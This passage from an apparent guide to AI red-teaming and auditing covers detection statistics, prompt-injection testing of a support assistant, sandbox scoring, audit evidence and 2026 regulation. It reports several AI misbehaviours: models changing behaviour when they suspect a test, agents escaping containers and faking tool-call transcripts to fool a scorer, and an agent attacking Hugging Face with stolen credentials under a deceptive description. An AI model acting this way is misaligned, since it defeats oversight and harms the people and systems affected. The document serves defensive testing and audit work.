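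Rare harms take far more attempts to detect than common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many attempts a test needs so that a product with a given true rate of harm has less than a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure. The test needs 299 attempts for a rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent. The largest of the eight public test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

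Kaur concludes that such collections are good enough to test for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If one hostile ticket in 10,000 could expose the whole customer database, ordinary testing would probably never reveal it. The company would need other evidence, such as a direct check that the database rejects the request whatever the model writes.

### Why human attempts are not independent

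The rule of three and the formula for repeated attempts both require independence, and human attacks rarely have it.

The 300 failed tickets might contain only 30 ideas, each in ten wordings. If an idea is hopeless, all ten wordings will probably fail, and the tenth failure adds almost no information. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 tickets then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to nearly 2 percent. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the grouping is strong.

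Skilled attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances improve as they go. Suppose a tester's first 20 tickets each have a 1 percent chance of success. By then she has worked out how the assistant decides who owns an account, and her next ten tickets each have a 20 percent chance. She has about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the 30 tickets. A team that measured only the early attempts and assumed a constant 1 percent would have predicted 26 percent.

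Attackers also share methods, so once someone publishes a ticket that works, every later attacker can start with it. One participant's idea worked in 21 scenarios of the later Gray Swan competition, so success in one scenario can make success in many others more likely.

For these reasons, Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. If five testers work separately on the support assistant for a week and all fail, the company has five trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper bound of about 45 percent on the chance that a sixth tester of the same kind would break in within a week.

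A good tester's failure to break an application can be strong evidence that it is acceptably secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the tester succeeds against an insecure application than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. If someone initially considers the two equally likely, one failed campaign should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe from 50 to 10 percent. If the campaign instead succeeded 85 percent of the time against safe systems, a failure would lower that estimate only to 40 percent.

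Kaur recommends measuring the testers' ability with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness in question, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result. The accounting company could make one by restoring the old database permission in a second replica and seeing which testers find it. If each tester had a 40 percent chance of finding a flaw of that difficulty, all five would miss it about 8 percent of the time, and they would miss a subtler flaw more often.

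### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Two teams that work separately can compare their findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch carry marks.

In an invented example, team A finds 20 flaws in the support assistant and team B finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. Team B finds 10 of team A's 20 flaws, so it seems to find about half of all the flaws. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, the total is 30. The general formula multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap: 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams find 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unseen.

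The estimate assumes that each flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. But some flaws are obvious and both teams find them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The hardest flaws may not affect the calculation. Suppose the application has another 20 flaws that appear only when a ticket is written in Japanese, and nobody on either team reads Japanese. Neither team's list would change, and the estimate would still be 5 unseen flaws when the true number was closer to 25.

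Anthropic's search for real break-ins during its tests had a blind spot of this kind. The search that led to the company's July disclosure missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Searching the original transcripts again, however carefully, could not have revealed it.

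The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work so that one attacks the sandbox and the other writes tickets, they will find few flaws in common, and that small overlap will raise the estimate of how many flaws remain. The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. With 8 shared flaws instead of 10, the same formula gives 10 or 11 unseen flaws, and with 12 it gives 2.

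The teams must also agree on what counts as one flaw. If team A lists every successful wording and team B lists only the underlying permission, they can't compare their lists. The method is most useful as a warning to continue testing when the estimate is high, since a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

### How layers combine

A sandbox protects the company when the model fails, so the two together should fail less often than either alone. Suppose a hostile ticket has a 10 percent chance of subverting the model, and separate tests suggest that the sandbox fails 5 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both occur is 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent.

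The second number should instead be how often the sandbox fails *when the model has been subverted*. An attacker who controls the model will aim its commands at the sandbox's weak points. If the sandbox fails in 60 percent of those cases, the combined figure is 6 percent, twelve times the first estimate.

Both layers can fail in 6 percent of the attacks the team counted only if the sandbox's 5 percent failure rate comes from a different set of tests, such as running a fixed list of hostile programs in the sandbox. If the sandbox failed in only 5 percent of the counted attacks, both layers could fail together in at most 5 percent of them.

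A single cause can defeat two layers at once. In the Cowork leak (also described in InfoQ, 2026), one malicious file got past both the model and the allowlist. The model's ability can also affect both layers. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. An upgrade could therefore make the model harder to subvert but better able to escape the sandbox.

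Sandboxes seldom fail at random, so a team's estimate of a 5 percent chance of failure usually reflects its doubt about whether the sandbox has a hole that an attacker can use. Over 50 tickets, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of subverting the model on each one will almost certainly succeed at least once. The chance of a breach is therefore close to 5 percent, the chance that the hole exists. If the team instead multiplied the two chances and treated each ticket as an independent 0.5 percent risk, it would wrongly get 22 percent.

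The compromised-model test gives the most direct evidence about the second layer. The team can also attack the whole replica and count breaches, which takes longer but avoids multiplying the layers' failure rates. By the rule of three, the team would need 600 independent attempts without a breach to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the breach rate is at most 0.5 percent.

### From the replica to the live product

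These calculations apply to the live product only if the tests resemble it. Kaur emphasises that an attack success rate depends on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule and the assumed attacker. Changing the method, the rule or the attacker can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The testers' time and skill limit what their failure to find a flaw can show. If two generalists find nothing in three days, that is little evidence that a specialist with a month would also find nothing. The team should record the hours it worked and when it found each new flaw. If testers were still finding serious flaws on the last afternoon, they probably stopped too soon.

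The way a model is used can greatly change the result. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent. Each figure applies to the setting tested, and none is strong evidence of how an assistant that reads tickets would perform.

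A model update can make old test results obsolete. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks that testers had used on its predecessor, but NIST found that attacks succeeded far more often once its staff designed them for the new version. That model is old, but the same could happen with any update.

*Errors in scoring* can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge scores about 80 percent of the responses from each correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so it reports success rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of attacks succeed, and a judge catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the failures. It will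 report a success rate of about 2.9 percent, and more than two-thirds of the successes it reports will be false.

A judge can also correctly detect that a model answered a request when the answer is harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the supposedly harmful requests in a widely used study included one for tips on using adult dating apps. There is nothing wrong with answering it, but doing so raises a model's attack success rate.

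Even with a perfectly measured success rate, the company can't predict how often attacks will happen. At a rate of 2 percent, the assistant could go a year without a breach if nobody attacks it, or have several in a day if someone writes a program to file malicious tickets. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist, so it is hard to check how closely the testers' attacks resemble real ones.

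### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI uses the term *evaluation awareness* for when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, recognised many of its tests and then generally behaved unusually well, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of the improvement.

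Siren is Anthropic's test of whether models will leave deliberately weakened sandboxes. The models often suspected they were being tested, and Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot tell whether this suspicion made them more careful.

Suspicion can also make a model less careful. Mythos 5 published its harmful package after deciding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real (iXBT, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, 2026). A team therefore can't correct its results by assuming that the live product will always behave worse than the replica.

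Hiding a test is also difficult. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an OpenClaw agent that, despite initial countermeasures, identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. The support assistant's replica would contain clues too. For example, names ending in ".test" are safe but reveal that the environment is a test. The company could instead use ordinary-looking names under a domain it owns, where outsiders can't register names.

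The team can check whether such clues affect the results by running the same attacks in two versions of the replica, one realistic and one obviously artificial. If the success rates differ, the reason may be that the model detected a test. If they don't differ, the model might still have detected that both were tests. The compromised-model test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a model.

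### A model results statement

Developers don't yet report prompt injection results in a common form, so readers can't compare or combine them. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

The statement below draws on a reporting template by Kaur and adds details that matter for an agent. It describes the 300 tickets from the first round of tests on the support assistant, and all entries are illustrative. A team would complete one statement for each kind of harm, and an auditor could check each one against the saved records.

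| What to report | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Customer A receives customer B's invoice data. The attacker can only file tickets. |
| Product and date | Exact versions of the model, system prompt, harness, tools and sandbox, with the usual safeguards on. Two weeks in March. |
| Differences from the live product | Stand-in mail server, 400 invented customers, no archive of old tickets. |
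| Testers | Two security testers and a support employee, 120 hours in total, with full knowledge of the defences. They found the last new flaw on day 6 of 10. |
| What counts as an attempt | One ticket, with the replica restored first. The testers tried 30 ideas in ten wordings each. |
| Successes and attempts | 6 of 300 tickets, from 2 of the 30 ideas. |
| Results of repeated attempts | One idea worked in 5 of 10 wordings and another in 1 of 10. The other 28 never worked. |
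| Uncertainty | 95 percent interval of about 1 to 22 percent of ideas. None for tickets, because wordings of the same idea are not independent. |
| How the team judged success | A program searched outgoing email for planted invoice references. It caught 19 of 20 staged leaks and raised no alarms on 200 ordinary tickets. |
| Positive control | Two of the three testers found a known flaw that developers had restored in a second replica. |
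| Where attacks stopped | The model requested B's invoice in 41 tickets. The database refused 30 requests, the mail server stopped 5 messages, and 6 leaked. |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | It mentioned the possibility in 12 of 300 transcripts, none of them from successful attacks. |
| What the team left out | Tickets in other languages, and attacks spread over several tickets. |
| What the result supports | A customer can obtain another customer's invoice data by filing a ticket. The result does not show how often real attackers would succeed. |
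| When to repeat the test | After the repair, and after any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions. |

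## How a programme is audited

A results statement is the testing team's own account of its work. In an audit, someone independent of the testers checks that account against evidence. For example, testers try to make the support assistant leak an invoice, and the company later claims that a leak was found and repaired and that the repair was tested. The auditor checks whether the records support that claim.

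The auditor can be an employee, provided she didn't run the tests, build the product or work for a manager who did. Customers usually trust an outsider more, though outsiders can have conflicts of interest too.

### The evidence to keep

The team should save its evidence during the test, because nobody can recreate much of it later. An auditor of the support assistant would ask for:

- *The rules of engagement*, signed and dated before testing began.
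- *The versions tested*, covering the model, the system prompt, the harness and the tools.
- *The sandbox configuration* that was running during the test, including the allowlist. A configuration file that nobody loaded proves nothing.
- *Full logs* of tickets, tool calls, database queries, network requests and outgoing email, including failed and abandoned attempts.
- *The findings*, each with a severity and the reason for it.
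- *The fixes*, with the date each one reached the live product.
- *The retests*, with the version tested and the name of the tester.
- *The accepted risks*, each with the name of the person who accepted it and a date for reconsidering it.

An agent can falsify some of these records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents did this during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. They escaped their containers and replaced part of the software that executed tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked calls. The ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

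An auditor should compare transcripts with records that the agent could not reach, such as the proxy's log and the messages stored on the mail server. The team can also make later changes to a log easier to detect by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every hash after it. If the team sends the latest hash to the auditor each evening, nobody can rebuild the chain without her noticing.

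### Tracing one finding

Suppose the auditor wants to check the leak caused by the hidden note in customer A's log file. She starts with the logs rather than the team's report, because checking the report against its supporting records would never reveal a leak the team had left out.

1. She searches the replica's outgoing email for planted invoice references and finds customer B's reference in a message to A. She then checks that the report includes this leak.
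2. She matches the email to the database query that fetched B's invoice and to the tool call in the transcript. All three should agree on the time and the ticket number.
3. She counts the runs. The logs should show 41: the original attack, 20 repeats and 20 runs without the note. If they show 55, she asks what happened in the other 14.
4. She compares the saved configuration with the version the report names.
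5. She reads the code change that limits the assistant to one customer's records, and finds the date it reached the live product. A team can easily repair the replica and forget the product.
6. She checks that the retest came after the fix and used the version customers now have. She also requests B's invoice herself with a token for A's ticket, and expects the database to refuse.
7. She looks for the decision about comparing two branches of one business, which the fix prevented. If the developers rebuilt that feature, there should be a new test of it. If the company accepted a risk, someone with authority should have signed for it.

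The auditor would trace every critical finding this way and a random sample of the rest. She should also sample the attempts that the team recorded as failures, because a faulty success check can miss a successful attack and leave no finding to trace.

### Matching access to the claim

An auditor can't confirm from documents alone that a sandbox works. The access she needs depends on the claim the company wants to make.

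| Access | A claim the auditor could check | What she would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company set the rules before testing, and a named manager accepted each remaining risk | That the documents describe what really happened |
| Replay of saved cases | The hostile log file no longer causes a leak | That the team tried the right attacks |
| Hands-on testing | A skilled outsider could not obtain B's invoice in a week | That the replica matches the live product |
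| Inspection of the infrastructure | The live sandbox, allowlist and permissions match those in the test | That no undiscovered flaw or later change undoes them |

If a company tells customers that its live product blocks all unlisted traffic, its auditor therefore needs the last kind of access. The auditor doesn't need an administrator's password, because an engineer can run the commands while the auditor watches and chooses what to inspect. This also reduces the risk that the audit exposes customers' data.

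The accounting company can't give the auditor access to systems it doesn't control. If another firm hosts the company's model, the auditor may have to rely on that firm's documents, and if the firm retires the model, she can't replay the old cases on it.

### A scale for sandboxes

For the sandbox alone, a common scale can help an auditor ask for the right evidence. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* introduced one in March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

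- *0, none:* the product enforces nothing at this layer.
- *1, cooperative:* the program inside can ignore or get around the restriction, as it can with a proxy setting that it is merely supposed to obey.
- *2, software-enforced:* separate software applies the restriction, and only an operator outside the sandbox can change it.
- *3, kernel-enforced:* the kernel applies the restriction, and even the operator can't weaken it during the session.
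- *4, structural:* the thing at risk doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A sandbox with no network device gets a 4 for its network layer.

The example scores below are for one possible design of the support assistant. They follow the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the scoring instructions.

| Layer | Design of the support assistant | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | gVisor between the script and the host kernel | 3 |
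| Resource limits | Host kernel caps memory and processor use | 3 |
| Filesystem boundary | Script sees only its own folder | 3 |
| Network boundary | Proxy outside the sandbox receives and checks all traffic | 2 |
| Credential management | Proxy adds the password, which never enters the sandbox | 4 |
| Action governance | Software checks each tool call against detailed rules | 2 |
| Observability and audit | Log of every command and tool call | 2 |

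A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can set each control. A network switch that can only be turned on or off gets 1, and a proxy that can allow reading but forbid deleting on the same site gets 3.

Like UK AISI's three axes, the taxonomy's layers have separate scores. E2B scores 4 for compute isolation because it uses microVMs, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. georgebuilds calls the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed credentials "a false sense of security".

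But the taxonomy's scoring instructions warn against treating a score card as a security audit, and recommend hands-on checks for any score of 3 or more. The project includes a program that can test a running sandbox. The chief executive of Coder, a vendor of such environments, points out in TechRadar that nearly all the taxonomy's product scores were inferred from documentation.

He also notes that the scale doesn't cover responses to a containment failure, such as cancelling credentials or shutting the agent down. He adds that it rates the quality of the logs but not how quickly an alert reaches a person, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI.

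For the support assistant, the larger gap is its authorised tools. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The design above passes easily, yet a hostile ticket might still cause the assistant to email B's invoice to A.

Scorers may also disagree about what counts as an escape hatch, which caps a layer's score at 1 under the instructions. Claude Code gets a 3 for compute isolation, although some commands can run outside its sandbox with the user's approval. A scorer who counted that as an escape hatch would give it a 1.

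### Threats to an auditor's independence

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. California's new law on AI auditors, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), permits reasonable pay but bars auditors with any other financial interest likely to impair their judgement. It also bars auditors from assessing their own work, so a firm that had run the red-team exercise on the support assistant could not then audit that exercise.

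The law forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of a job offer soon afterwards.

The choice of scope can mislead readers even when every sentence of a report is true. If the accounting company asks for an audit of the shell's sandbox alone, the sandbox may pass while the mail tool leaks invoices. California's law requires the report to state its scope, anything within that scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The law doesn't require a list of what the company excluded from the scope, but an auditor should include that list anyway.

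Some confidentiality is legitimate, at least until the developers have repaired the flaws. But a company that can keep the whole report secret can withhold a bad one and publish a later, better one. The contract should let the company remove personal data and withhold technical details until it has repaired the flaws, with each deletion visibly marked. It should not let the company change the conclusions or prevent their publication. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require either of them to publish it.

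### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in tested most of these arrangements. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

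OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they could not run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. In the access table's terms, they had excellent documents but could not replay the incident or inspect the infrastructure.

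The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined mainly because they hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked, and stealing answers seems to have been a weaker motive.

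Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks. They held the flags back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not turned on this check. The agents tried to fake transcripts for the same reason, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

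The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they objected that this search might miss relevant agents, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for the message board's name, some of which they already had. They then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of the support assistant could run the same check on a sample of outgoing emails.

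The original plan allowed only two days, and the extra visits corrected a misunderstanding. Until the third one, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

The investigators didn't have time to read all of the more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught only later. One analysis agent described how another agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis agents lied.

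OpenAI chose the dates, and all seven questions concerned the agents or the test. None covered why staff had let the run of 27 June continue, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the deletions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

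*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* is unusually frank about the pressure its investigators were under. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their claims. A commenter on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

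The report is strong evidence of what the agents did over a few days in July, but it shows very little about how well OpenAI manages its tests. METR had itself proposed a broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge the developer's remedies, and could take weeks or months.

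### What the rules require in late 2026

Most of the new duties fall on companies that train the largest models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing and document it. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models to help show compliance. Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions.

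Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the laws in California and New York, like parts of the EU's AI Act, mainly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois went further in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require a yearly outside audit. The audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

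An auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires it to follow its own safety framework. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, gives the auditor access to all the materials she reasonably needs, but lets the developer restrict her note-taking and require her to work on its premises. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

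California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't itself require anyone to hire one. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for organisations that verify AI systems, according to the Office of Senator McNerney.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirement | Effect on the accounting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing | None directly |
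| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | None directly |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law | Registration from 2029, independence, and a report that states its limits | Applies to its auditor if a state law requires the controls |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that choose to verify AI systems | Appropriate expertise, from January 2027 | Optional |
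| NIST and OWASP guidance | Anyone who adopts it | Recommended practices | Optional, unless a contract demands it |

A company that builds an application on someone else's model therefore has few duties under these rules. The EU's Act also regulates high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, but those duties do not yet apply, and an assistant that repairs invoice exports probably isn't high-risk. The company probably has more duties under privacy law and its contracts with customers.

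Voluntary guidance can carry some weight in an audit. Coder's chief executive describes OWASP's material on agents as a useful checklist and NIST's risk management framework as a guide to running an organisation, and neither produces a score for a sandbox. But AB 1405 requires registered auditors to name the standards they apply, and lists NIST's among its examples. A client can then ask whether the auditor followed the named standards.

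### The case for and against outside audits

Outsiders ask for records that insiders hadn't thought to examine. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models only while preparing files for METR, and OpenAI widened its search after METR questioned its selection of transcripts. Customers also need a way to check a company's claims, since they can't attack its product themselves. *AB 1405* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's first draft, presents third-party audits as a way to give the public this assurance.

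The critics also have a good case. Audits cost money that a small company might otherwise spend on testing, and few people understand both agents and sandboxes. Coder's chief executive notes that OpenAI and Hugging Face needed weeks to analyse the July attack, and he expects a central agency without their expertise to take much longer. He still wants outsiders to audit the laboratories' own safeguards.

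A more troubling criticism is that people mistake a passed test for proof of safety. The accounting company could put a certificate on its website after an audit that covered only one kind of harm, took place in a replica, and used a model the company replaced the following month. Few visitors would ask about these limits. In Illinois, a developer could pass its audit by following a weak framework. A pass might do harm if managers cancelled the next round of testing because of it.

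The danger comes mostly from vague claims. A customer learns almost nothing from "Independently audited for security." "On 14 May, an outside auditor confirmed that the live database refuses requests for other customers' invoices" is narrow enough to check, and a reader can see what it leaves out. The accounting company could probably obtain a statement like that in a few days, for much less than a full audit. It should publish the statement with the date and the version, and withdraw it when the assistant's permissions or the database's rules change.
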